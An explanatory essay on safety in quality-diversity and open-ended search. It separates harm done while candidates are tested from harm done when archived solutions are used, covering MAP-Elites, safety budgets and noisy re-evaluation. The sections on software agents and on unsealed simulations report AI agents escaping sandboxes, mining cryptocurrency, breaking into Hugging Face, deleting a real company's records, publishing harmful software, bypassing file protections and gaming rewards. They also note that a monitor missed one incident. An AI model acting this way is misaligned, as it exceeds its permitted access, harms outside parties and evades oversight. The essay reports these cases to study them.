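# Safety during a search and safety of the archive it produces

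## How a search fills an archive, and where it can do harm

A search algorithm solves a design problem by trial and error. It proposes a candidate, such as a robot body, a walking gait or a computer program, runs it, and uses its score to decide what to propose next. Most search algorithms look for a single best solution. Quality-diversity search, which came out of evolutionary computation in the early 2010s, is meant to return a collection of solutions, called an archive. The solutions differ in ways the user cares about, and each is as good as the search can make it for its kind.

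A candidate can do damage while the search is testing it, and a solution can do damage later, when somebody takes it out of the archive and uses it. A search can limit one kind of harm but not the other, because the loop that fills the archive keeps only a small and heavily selected part of what the search tried.

### The MAP-Elites loop

The standard example is the algorithm MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed account of it. Before the search starts, the user chooses a performance measure f(x), which scores candidate x, and a short list of features b(x) along which the user wants variety. In the paper's running example, the candidates are robot designs, performance is speed, and the features are height, weight and energy used per metre. The algorithm divides the range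 of each feature into intervals, so that the features together form a grid. Each cell stands for one kind of robot, such as tall, heavy and efficient. The best candidate found so far for a cell is its elite.

The search then runs as follows.

1. It generates a batch of random candidates, tests each one, and puts it in the cell that matches its features. Where several land in the same cell, the best one stays.
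2. It picks an occupied cell at random and takes the elite there as a parent.
3. It alters a copy of the parent at random, or mixes it with a second parent, to make a child.
4. It runs the child, in simulation or in the world, and records its performance and its features.
5. It looks up the cell that matches those features. If the cell is empty, the child moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the child takes over only by scoring higher, and the algorithm discards the old elite. A child that does not score higher goes no further.

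Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the time or the computing budget runs out. Suppose the cell for tall, light robots holds a design that walks at 0.30 metres per second. If a short, heavy robot produces a child that is tall and light and walks at 0.35 metres per second, the child replaces the design in that cell, even though its parent came from another part of the grid.

Two properties of this loop matter for safety. First, nobody can design a child to land in a particular cell, because the relation between design and behaviour is too complicated to work backwards from. With the plain algorithm, the user has to run a child to learn what it does, including whether it is dangerous. Second, a child competes only with the occupant of its own cell. A low-scoring robot stays in the archive if it is the only one of its kind, and so does an unsafe one, unless the user has built safety into the score or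 the entry rule.

Other quality-diversity methods use the same cycle with different components. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a survey of the field, describes them all as four repeated steps: select parents and alter them, evaluate the results, consider each for the collection, and update any scores that guide the next selection. In the pseudocode in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), each cell still holds at most one elite, and only a strictly better candidate replaces it. Some systems that search for programs with language models also use this loop. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for writing and revising programs, keeps a database inspired by MAP-Elites, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, sorts programs into cells by features such as complexity and applies the same replacement rule.

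### What open-ended search adds

A MAP-Elites grid is fixed from the start. Mouret and Clune count this as a drawback because an algorithm that never adds a new type of cell cannot, by definition, be open-ended. Open-ended search removes that limit. It has no fixed goal that would end the search once reached, and its design keeps pushing it towards results unlike those it has already produced. In POET, one of the better-known examples, each agent in a population has its own obstacle course. The courses mutate while the agents learn, and agents periodically transfer between courses, so the problems change along with the solutions.

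Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer watches the sequence of things a system produces and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the item made at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has a higher expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if seeing more history always lowers the expected error, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later images are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

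The novelty condition makes such a search hard to certify. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that checking safety once, at deployment, is not enough. Even if an observer correctly judges one product's risk to be acceptable, a later product of the same process may exceed the acceptable level. This is a logical possibility, not a forecast, because items that are harder to predict are not necessarily more dangerous. Real systems also fall short of the definition in the long run. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can handle every terrain its settings allow.

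### How little of the search the archive keeps

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to build a repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that the robot could find another way to walk after an injury. The features were the share of time each leg spent on the ground, divided into five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. One run evaluated 40 million candidates in a simulator, which took about two weeks on a multi-core computer. The finished map held roughly 13,000 gaits, or about one candidate in 3,000. The map was nearly full, so most of the other candidates were discarded in favor of a better gait in the same cell.

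Even a candidate that enters the archive may not stay there. Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, measured entry and survival separately, using a method without a grid. Their archive has a set number of places, and after every batch the algorithm ranks old and new candidates together and keeps the top-ranked ones. A candidate ranks high if it behaves differently from those that perform at least as well. Each run produced 256 children in each of 10,000 generations, or 2.56 million in all. About 13% of the children entered the archive on a simulated arm, 10% on a four-legged robot and 4% on a two-legged walker. For the arm, that is about 330,000 admissions to an archive that holds at most 4,096 candidates. Calamita and colleagues also found that the parent traits associated with easy entry were often the opposite of those associated with long survival.

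So a finished archive is a poor source for the history of the search. A candidate that knocked over a shelf and scored badly is absent from it. So is one that knocked over a shelf, scored well, held a cell for a while and then lost it to a faster rival. Someone who wants that history needs a log of every evaluation, and some systems keep one. In the program search that *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes, the software records every program that its agents submit, failures included, and separately maintains MAP-Elites grids of the winners. (The paper uses the word "archive" for the full log, where most of the field means the selected collection.)

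Some searches don't discard most of what they generate. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-ended search over coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software and, in this case, to rewrite their own code. Its archive keeps every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score, because a weak agent may become the ancestor of a strong one. This was practical because each run produced only 80 new agents. The selection is still not neutral, since the archive leaves out the agents that broke.

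### Evaluation harm and deployment harm

Evaluation harm is harm that a search causes by testing candidates, whether or not it keeps them. Deployment harm is harm that people or machines cause by using solutions from the archive. Assessing either kind requires a stated safety limit, such as a minimum distance from a wall or a maximum load on a motor. A violation is an evaluation or use that breaks this limit. A safety limit differs from a feasibility constraint, which only marks a design as unusable.

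For years the field could mostly ignore evaluation harm. As Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) explain in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, quality-diversity algorithms need millions of evaluations, and researchers have run them mainly in simulators, where a bad outcome is not dangerous. Tests on a physical robot can do real harm. Lim and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to learn its gaits in a real space with obstacles, so they trained a model to predict where each new gait would take the robot, and let the robot execute only gaits predicted to end in a safe region.

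However, real-world testing goes back at least to the 2015 paper, in which Mouret and Clune also ran MAP-Elites on a physical arm made of servos and flexible drainpipe because its motion was too hard to simulate. The methods section gives 420 evaluations per run, all on the real arm, while the main text gives 640. The grid had only 64 cells, so even with the lower figure, at least 356 of the postures the arm physically adopted are missing from the final map. The paper reports no damage, but if any of those postures had strained a joint, the map would not show it.

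By contrast, the 40 million tests that built the map for Cully and colleagues' robot were harmless. The risk began when the injured robot tried gaits from the map on a real floor, in a median of eight trials across four kinds of damage. Those trials were also a small search, with its own tests and scores. Whether a run counts as an evaluation or a use therefore depends on the search in question. For the search that built the map, the floor trials were uses.

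The precautions for the two harms differ as well. Zhang and colleagues ran all their self-modifying agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, which guards against harm during testing. They also did not deploy the resulting agents in real development environments, which guards against harm from use. Neither precaution can replace the other, because sandboxing does not make a dangerous agent any safer outside the sandbox, and deciding not to deploy an agent does not undo damage it caused during testing.

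Two invented searches will serve as a running example. Both explore the same problem under the same safety limit, and each makes 10,000 evaluations.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations during the search | 400 (4%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Elites in the final archive | 200 | 150 |
| Unsafe elites | 2 (1%) | 3 (2%) |

B was the safer search, breaking the limit 10 times compared with 400 for A. But A produced the safer archive, with 1% of its elites unsafe compared with 2% of B's. The violation rates in the second row are search-time measures, which cover every evaluation, including those of discarded candidates, while the percentages in the last row are archive measures, which cover only what the search kept.

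Such a pair could arise from two different designs. Search A runs any candidate and subtracts a heavy penalty from the score of each one that exceeds the limit. Unsafe candidates then lose nearly every contest, and the two that remain are in cells where the search found nothing better. Search B screens each candidate with a predictive model before running it, so few violations occur, but it scores by speed alone. An unsafe candidate that passes the screen and is fast therefore wins its cell. If every unsafe elite already exceeded the limit in its own test, A kept 2 of its 400 violators and B kept 3 of its 10. Which search does more harm overall depends on how often people use the archive and how bad each violation is.

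### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, which set the terms for much of the later discussion, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) do not distinguish safety during a search from safety of the archive it produces. They attribute the safety problem of open-ended search to a tension between control and creativity. In an ordinary, directed search, the designer writes down the goal more or less as it is. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and an environment and hopes that something valuable emerges, as a funding body does with research. They compare two societies pursuing a new technology. In one, scientists study what they like and share everything, and dangerous discoveries spread along with useful ones. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may know about it, and progress suffers. They believe it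 is unknown how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk, and they offer few confident recommendations.

Ecoffet and colleagues mainly ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search "such that its products are safe". Under the heading "Selective Discovery", they turn to the search process and ask how a search could find desirable points without ever evaluating catastrophic ones, such as robot controllers that damage the robot. In a passage on the gap between simulation and reality, they trace many near-term risks to agents that fail once they leave the simulator, which is deployment harm. They discuss both kinds of harm but do not name them as a pair or consider that a search might avoid one and cause the other.

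The two benchmarks they propose under "Selective Discovery" show what this leaves out. In one, a MAP-Elites search should fill a list of desirable niches with high-scoring solutions and never discover a high-scoring solution for any niche on a list of undesirable ones. The best score in a MAP-Elites cell never falls during a run, so the finished map is enough to check whether the search passed. A search could pass even after running any number of low-scoring candidates from the undesirable niches. In the other benchmark, the search must find as many novel policies as possible without evaluating any that crash into a wall. The finished archive isn't enough to check this, because a policy that crashed may never have entered it.

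## Harm from testing candidates during the search

Researchers in safe optimization define every bad test as an irreversible loss, and the user decides beforehand how many such losses to accept. That number is zero in a benchmark where no policy may crash into a wall, but a few losses are acceptable in many real searches.

### Safe optimization and the safety budget

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, write the problem as

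maximize y(x) = f(x) + ε, subject to y(x) ≥ h.

Here x is a candidate, f(x) is its true performance, and h is a threshold that the user knows in advance. The measurement noise ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The search has no formula for f and obtains y(x) only by testing x, which is expensive. A test that returns a value below h is an unsafe evaluation and does irreversible damage, for instance to a machine or a patient.

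The safety budget is the number of unsafe evaluations the user will tolerate, usually zero or a small whole number. The search stops when it uses up either this budget or its ordinary evaluation budget. The search often starts from safe seeds, a few candidates the user already knows are safe.

Because of the noise, the same design can pass one test and break the machine in the next. If σ is 0.1 and a candidate's true performance is 0.1 above the threshold h, about 16% of its tests will still fall below h. Kim and colleagues therefore choose their seeds with a margin, f(x) − 1.96σ ≥ h, which keeps the chance of an unsafe result at 2.5% or less per test.

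For simplicity, they use one number to measure both performance and safety, so any candidate that performs badly enough counts as unsafe. That does not suit walking robots, where a slow gait may be harmless and a fast one dangerous. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024), which adapts a widely used evolutionary optimizer to safe optimization, measures performance and safety separately. Its search minimizes f(x) subject to s₁(x) ≤ h₁, s₂(x) ≤ h₂ and so on. Each s is a safety function, such as the load on a motor, with its own limit h, and a candidate that exceeds any limit is unsafe.

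This version fits the two invented searches, A and B, whose safety limit is separate from their score. With a safety budget of 20, search B would complete its 10,000 evaluations, since it breaks the limit only 10 times. Search A breaks it in 4% of evaluations. If the violations were evenly spaced, A would have to stop after about 500 evaluations and return whatever archive it had by then.

A safety budget is a stopping rule, so it cannot prevent the first accident. When Kim and colleagues set the budget to zero in their experiments, a run ended after its first unsafe evaluation, when the damage would already have happened. Avoiding that evaluation depends on how well the algorithm predicts which candidates are dangerous.

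"Safety budget" has another meaning in constrained reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards while a separate signal records costs, such as collisions. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for slack added to the cost limit early in training so that the program can explore more freely. The method then tightens the limit, and the program gradually comes to meet it in the final stage. Exceeding the limit early on does not end the run, although it could under the rule of Kim and colleagues.

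### Safety constraints and feasibility constraints

Most optimization problems have milder limits, called feasibility constraints. A design that breaks one is useless in practice, perhaps because it lies outside an instrument's range or fails a design requirement. The search can break these constraints any number of times. Each time, it wastes a test, gives the candidate a penalty or no score, and continues. Engineers can often predict these failures from a mathematical model and skip the test.

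A candidate can break a feasibility constraint without breaking a safety constraint, and vice versa. A robot leg too long for the workshop's printer is infeasible but harmless. A gait that the robot can perform but that sends it down a flight of stairs is feasible but unsafe.

The formula for a constraint doesn't show whether testing a candidate that violates it does harm. For example, a rule may require the load on a knee motor to stay below 5 newton-metres. Testing a gait that reaches 7 only uses a fraction of a second of computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it may strip the gears.

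Unsafe tests can also leave gaps in the record. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), an earlier survey by the same three researchers, points out that an unsafe test may break the object under test before anyone can measure it. The survey treats the missing safety reading as a violation. A log that drops failed measurements would therefore leave out some of the worst tests.

### From simulators to patients

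The acceptable number of accidents depends mostly on where the candidate runs. In a pure simulation, a fall or collision only changes numbers in memory. A software agent usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose files and programs are disposable, although the computer underneath is real. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, says this isolation is non-negotiable for agents that operate websites. A learning agent tries actions that its developers did not anticipate, and it could press a live delete button thousands of times overnight. The guide says to keep agents on a copy or mock version of the site until they go into production, and to require a person's approval for risky actions even then.

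For physical robots, *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* suggests setting the budget to the number of spare robots. In medicine, the budget is usually zero. Kim and colleagues give the example of research on rats with spinal cord injuries, in which researchers searched for patterns of electrical stimulation that would produce useful activity in the leg muscles. A bad pattern could set back an animal's recovery.

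A search with no budget for accidents can still try new candidates if it assumes that small changes in a candidate have small effects. SafeOpt, an algorithm from the same line of research, counts an untested candidate x as safe if some candidate z that it already considers safe satisfies

l(z) − L · d(z, x) ≥ h.

Here l(z) is a cautious lower estimate of z's result, d(z, x) is the distance between the two candidates, and L is the fastest rate at which results can change with distance. Suppose the threshold is 10, the lower estimate for a known candidate is 14, and results can drop by at most 2 per unit of distance. Every candidate within 2 units of it is then safe to test, and good results near the edge let the search move further out. The main weakness is that the user has to know L beforehand. If the estimate of L is too low, the search will classify dangerous candidates as safe, and if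 it is too high, the search will barely move. The search also cannot reach a second safe region beyond a wide dangerous gap, however good the solutions there are.

### Lethal environments

Without an assumption of that kind, banning unsafe tests also rules out new designs. In 2011, Allmendinger and Knowles made this point in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* about equipment that engineers can reprogram but can't replace if a test destroys it. They reasoned that if any untested design might destroy the equipment, a search that tests only safe designs can't innovate at all, so some losses are worth accepting.

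One example is a robotic capsule that a patient will eventually swallow so that doctors can examine or treat the body from inside. The developers have a fixed number of prototypes in animal trials and send each one new control software by radio. Faulty software can wreck the capsule that receives it, leaving one fewer for the rest of the run, so the search can test fewer programs at a time. The stock of capsules is therefore a safety budget, but every accident slows the search, whereas a simple limit on the number of accidents would have no effect until it was reached.

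Allmendinger and Knowles simulated the problem on artificial landscapes. Each design was a string of 50 bits, and each run started with 30 simulated hardware units and lasted up to 200 generations. A design was lethal if it scored below the 250th best of 1,000 random designs, so roughly three out of four random designs would have destroyed a unit. On very rugged landscapes, where a small change in the design can sharply alter its score, a fairly standard evolutionary algorithm lost all its units after about 25 generations on average.

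The danger changed which algorithms did well. On one rugged landscape, a group of hill-climbers, each improving its own design independently, reached an average best score of 0.743 when no designs were lethal, but only 0.665 when bad designs were. A more conservative method that bred only from the best design available scored 0.721 without the danger and 0.710 with it. The independent climbers had spread across the landscape, which helps when failure is harmless, but designs far from any proven one are more likely to be fatal.

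This is a problem for quality-diversity search, which aims for variety. However, Allmendinger and Knowles did not test a quality-diversity algorithm, and the algorithms they did test sought a single high score. A search meant to build an archive may have good reason to accept losing more equipment in exchange for variety. Allmendinger and Knowles advise spending more on units at the start, because a large fleet tested over a few generations did better than a small fleet tested over many. In further experiments, they let an algorithm learn when to take risks. One policy that did well became more random only near the end of the run, and only if enough units were left.

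### Software agents in training

Reinforcement learning for language-model agents has the same structure. In each episode, the current model attempts a task in a sandbox and receives a reward, and the training program then adjusts the model. The process keeps one model instead of an archive, but every episode is still an evaluation. A natural safety limit is that the agent must stay inside its sandbox.

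*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent model called ROME, describes a breach of that limit. A cloud firewall alerted the developers to suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an outside attack or a faulty network setting. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and the developers found in the training logs that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts contained no instructions to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

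These were violations under Kim and colleagues' definition, but a safety budget would not have stopped the run because nobody was counting them. The definition assumes that each test returns a safety reading. Here, the only reading came from a firewall outside the training program, and the training curves had shown no sign of a problem.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mundane damage on DSec, the sandbox platform where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One installation runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. A single computer can hold up to 3,200 containers, which are sandboxes that share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. One agent crashed a kernel with an ordinary file search that triggered a bug. Another, in a security exercise, crashed the kernel by running commands in its own sandbox instead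 of on the intended target. A third left a command printing without end, which filled tens of gigabytes of storage. Another agent, looking for leaked answers, deliberately tried to get around file protections, damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

Such accidents can affect other tasks on the same infrastructure. Huang and colleagues note that an outage can make agents fail their tasks and so corrupt the reward. In a quality-diversity search, a good candidate could similarly lose its cell because another candidate running on the same computer crashed it during the test. The platform restricts access to files and networks, but Huang and colleagues say that these controls solve only part of the problem and are not a general defence against kernel crashes.

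Other developers may have less protection. *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks during training, found that several open-source projects for training coding agents use no sandbox. Developers may also loosen restrictions so that an agent's tools will work. According to the study, the risks it examines usually need special conditions to appear, so a project without a sandbox hasn't necessarily caused harm.

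In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these runs found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another messages in an internal software service, even in training environments that allowed neither. By 4 July, heavy agent activity had knocked the service out. One team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage did not yet understand what it meant. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research (2026), later investigated what happened in July but did not cover the training period, so OpenAI's own account is the only one for May and June.

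### When a simulation is not sealed

Researchers allow risky tests in a simulation because they believe nothing can get out. If they are wrong, the experiment has no limit on safety violations and may have no one watching for them. Anthropic has assessed four such incidents, all in cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The prompts described the tests as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the models online. One model published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records there.

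Whether a test does evaluation harm therefore depends on what the candidate can reach, regardless of what the experimenters believe. A count based on the planned set-up would have included none of these incidents. The mistaken belief that an environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic later ran new monitoring software on the transcripts, it missed the incident with the harmful software because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated.

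At 3 million sandboxes a day, a fault that lets one run in a million escape would produce three escapes a day. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants the model to try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

The choice of tasks also affects the risk of harm. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in messages to one another during the incident were among those 198. In its guidance, Anthropic asks partners to confirm that a task has a solution before they set it, because agents that cannot finish a task often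 look for a way around it.

Violations of this kind can take months to come to light, which is too late for a stopping rule that depends on counting them. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was not found until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

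### One irreversible loss or many small ones

A safety budget gives every violation the same weight. This is reasonable for capsules, because each accident destroys one capsule, but it can be badly misleading for software agents, whose violations can differ greatly in harm. The four Anthropic incidents involved seven runs, or about 1.5 for every 100 million transcripts in the wider search. That rate is tiny, yet a real company lost records. The agent that filled a disk at DeepSeek also counts as one violation, although an engineer can delete the output.

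Some damage is easy to reverse because it stays within the search. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards and went back to a version from three days earlier, losing three days of training. A developer can restore its own model this way, but not another company's database that a candidate has damaged.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, notes that limiting the expected total cost of a run guarantees nothing about any single run. For example, an average limit of 1 allows a robot to scratch its paint in every run, at a cost of 1 each time, but it also allows a robot to do no damage in 999 runs out of 1,000 and cause damage with a cost of 1,000 in the other.

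It is better to set a separate limit for each kind of accident, for example 20 scratches and no falls. The version of the problem with several safety functions allows this, as long as the user can say in advance which accidents are irreversible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents suggest that predicting this is harder for software agents than for robots, since the developers had not foreseen how the damage would happen.

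Small harms can also add up without any violation. A motor may survive each of 10,000 loads just under its limit and then fail from wear. If every safety function evaluates each test separately, the log will contain no violations before the breakdown. The user would also have to track total wear, and whether a candidate is safe to test would then depend on all the earlier tests.

### Harm from candidates that the search discards

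Rejecting a dangerous candidate protects later users, but it doesn't undo any damage the candidate did during its test. In the algorithms that Allmendinger and Knowles studied on the capsule problem, a lethal design never enters the population. The final designs are therefore all safe by the study's threshold, even if the search has destroyed 25 of its 30 capsules.

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also a discarded candidate. OpenAI had never planned to release it and quarantined it after the incident. No customer used the model, so the harm came from evaluating it, and the quarantine could only prevent further harm.

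The test conditions were also more dangerous than ordinary use. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had run them without the safeguards it applies to released products. It later repeated the cybersecurity test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software in place, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

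## Harm from using what the archive holds

The safety of a finished archive depends on both what it holds and how people choose from it. For example, an archive of gaits can be safe for a user who always picks the slowest gait but dangerous for one who always picks the fastest.

### Measuring the safety of an archive

Let pᵢ be the chance that one use of elite i breaks the safety limit. Let qᵢ be the chance that the user picks elite i. Together, the q values express the user's rule, such as "take the fastest" or "take one at random". Three numbers can then describe the safety of the archive:

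- the share of unsafe elites, meaning those whose pᵢ exceeds a tolerance such as 1%;
- the worst elite, meaning the largest pᵢ in the archive;
- the expected violation rate, Σ qᵢpᵢ, which is the share of uses that will break the limit in the long run.

These can conflict. Suppose three archives, X, Y and Z, hold 100 elites each, and their safe elites never break the limit. The user always takes the fastest elite that suits the job.

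| | Archive X | Archive Y | Archive Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe elites | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that an unsafe elite breaks the limit when used (worst elite) | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| How often the rule picks an unsafe elite | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Expected violation rate | 18% | 10% | 2% |

X has the smallest share of unsafe elites, Y has the mildest worst elite, and Z has the lowest violation rate. If the user picked at random instead, X would have the lowest violation rate, at 0.9%, compared with 2% for Y and 2.5% for Z.

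If the user picks an elite at random and every unsafe elite fails every time, the violation rate equals the share of unsafe elites. If the user wants to cause harm and knows which elite is the most dangerous, the violation rate equals the figure for the worst elite.

The earlier comparison of searches A and B depended on an unstated assumption that the user picks at random. A's archive looked safer only for such a user. A user who needs the kind of robot in one of A's two unsafe cells will get an unsafe one every time. B's unsafe elites may be among its fastest, and a user who wants a fast robot will tend to choose them.

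The usual measures of an archive do not account for safety. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the standard measures as coverage (the number of filled cells), the QD-score (the sum of the elites' normalized scores), and the best single score. An unsafe elite counts towards these like any other, so deleting it lowers the coverage by one.

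### Lucky elites

To compute any of the safety measures, the user needs to know each pᵢ. The archive's own records are a poor guide to these values because most quality-diversity algorithms test each candidate only once. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a controller that gets a robot to walk in only 1% of runs. If the robot walks in that one test, the algorithm keeps the controller as a walker. A search that tests 100 controllers like this has a 63% chance of making this mistake at least once.

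Selection makes this worse than ordinary measurement error. Suppose 100 gaits truly walk at 0.30 metres per second, and the speed sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 100 readings will be about 0.35 on average, and the cell keeps that gait with that score. After that, a new gait can replace it only by being much faster or by having an even larger error in its favour. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extract-QD Framework* that recorded scores can climb in this way until they are unrealistic.

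The same thing happens to safety records. Suppose a search rejects any candidate that breaks the limit in its single test, and the fastest gaits for one cell fall over in half of all runs. If the search tests ten of these gaits, the chance that at least one stays upright is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. That gait takes the cell because it is faster than the steadier ones. No elite in the archive then has a recorded violation, but this one will fall in about half of its runs. A longer search gives risky candidates more chances to pass.

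Luck can also put an elite in the wrong cell. Flageat and colleagues describe a sensor that misreads a four-legged gait as a three-legged one. The gait then displaces genuine three-legged gaits from the cell because it is faster than any of them. A user whose robot had lost a leg would look in that cell and find a gait that needs all four. MAP-Elites even favours erratic candidates. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) cites earlier observations that a candidate whose behaviour varies widely from run to run easily fills several cells and so survives better.

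### Re-evaluating the archive

Flageat and Cully treat each solution's performance f and features d as random quantities. They aim to fill the archive so that the sum of expected performances, Σ E[fᵢ], is as large as possible, with each elite's expected features E[dᵢ] inside its own cell. To check how close an algorithm has come to this aim, they re-run every elite 512 times after the search, take the median performance and features, and place the elites in a new, empty archive, called the corrected archive, under the usual rules.

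They chose 512 re-runs by experiment. They treated the result of 16,384 re-runs as close to the truth and found that the error stopped falling noticeably beyond 512. Earlier studies had averaged 50 re-runs. The loss is (Q − Q′)/Q, where Q is the QD-score that the search recorded and Q′ is the QD-score of the corrected archive. An archive with a recorded score of 800 and a corrected score of 200 has a loss of 75%.

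Flageat and Cully compared MAP-Elites with methods designed for noisy tests on a simulated arm and three simulated walking robots. MAP-Elites consistently had the highest loss of the methods they considered. On three of the four tasks, its loss was higher than that of a version that only proposed random candidates. They explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing near-copies of the same solutions until one scores well by chance. On the two-legged walker, the random version also produced a better corrected archive than MAP-Elites did.

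In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) report results for a simulated four-legged robot whose cells stand for 1,024 places where it could end up. They re-ran each elite 1,024 times. The corrected QD-score, which could reach 1,024 at most, was 118 for MAP-Elites, 307 for a version that averaged 32 tests of each candidate, and 766 for ARIA, their method for repairing a finished archive. ARIA adjusts each elite until it lands more reliably in its own cell, then fills the empty cells. It needed about 430 million evaluations, and the other methods had the same budget.

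An elite in the wrong cell is a safety problem for this robot, because the robot walks to a place the user did not choose. Grillotti and colleagues also added up the elites' chances of landing in their own cells, and the total was 13.4 for MAP-Elites and 454 for ARIA. Each elite adds at most 1 to the QD-score, so the corrected MAP-Elites archive must have held roughly 118 elites or more. Its elites therefore had an average chance of about 11% at best of landing in their own cells.

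Even slight noise can cause such losses. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), only the robot's starting joint positions varied between runs. Some controllers let the robot fall when it started from an unlucky position, and every algorithm's archive scored lower on re-evaluation than it had during the search.

These corrected measures assess performance, so anyone who wants the share of unsafe elites has to adapt them. A median hides any failure that happens less than half the time. A gait that falls in 200 of 512 re-runs can have the same median speed as one that never falls, so the user should count the falls instead. When two elites land in the same cell of the corrected archive, only the better one stays, so an unsafe elite can be missing from the measure but still be in the archive that people use.

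How a user picks solutions from the archive also affects the corrected results. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites* compares the best recorded score with the best corrected score, but these can belong to different elites. A user who takes the elite with the best recorded score may therefore lose more than the difference between the two scores. Flageat and Cully tested this effect directly on Deep-Grid, a method that keeps several solutions in each cell. They normally measured Deep-Grid by drawing solutions from each cell at random, with better odds for high scorers. When they used only the top scorer in each cell, the corrected score fell slightly.

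A search can also re-test its elites while it runs. Extract-ME, the algorithm that Flageat and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a quarter of its tests (32 in a batch of 128) to re-test solutions that it takes out of the archive, and the rest to test new candidates. It adds each new result to the solution's record and returns the solution to the archive only if it qualifies under the same rules as a new candidate. Extract-ME did as well as the best existing method on each of their noisy benchmark tasks, and it beat all existing methods on the four-legged robot.

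Flageat and Cully found that testing every new gait many times before adding it to the archive can hold back the search, even though it might seem safer. Early gaits are unreliable, but some of them lead to good ones later, so it can be better to add them first and retest them afterwards.

Extract-ME is designed to estimate average scores accurately, which doesn't guarantee that the elites are safe. A robot may fall more often with a fast gait than with a slow one, even if the fast gait has the better average score. Flageat and colleagues note that other methods already balance reliability against performance, but they left that problem out of their own experiments. Re-testing also adds evaluations, which take little time or money in a simulator but can be slow, expensive and harmful on a real robot.

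### Errors that repetition cannot find

Re-running an elite in the same simulator removes the effect of luck but not the simulator's own mistakes. Suppose the simulator measures the load on a knee motor. Its reading for gait x is

s(x) + b(x) + ε,

where s(x) is the true load, b(x) is the simulator's error for that gait, and ε is noise that changes from run to run. Averaging N readings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √N but leaves b(x) as it was. If the limit is 5 newton-metres, the true load is 5.5 and the simulator reads 1 too low, the average will settle at 4.5. After 512 re-runs, the user will be very sure of the wrong answer.

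The search also selects for these errors. Of two gaits with the same true load, the one whose load the simulator underestimates is more likely to pass the safety test and enter the archive. Elites can therefore have larger errors than a random sample of candidates would suggest. This is a risk for any archive built in simulation and used on a real machine, such as the gait map of Cully and colleagues' injured robot. Users can make some of the errors show up as failures by varying the simulator's settings between re-runs, for instance by making the floor more or less slippery, but this works only for errors they think of.

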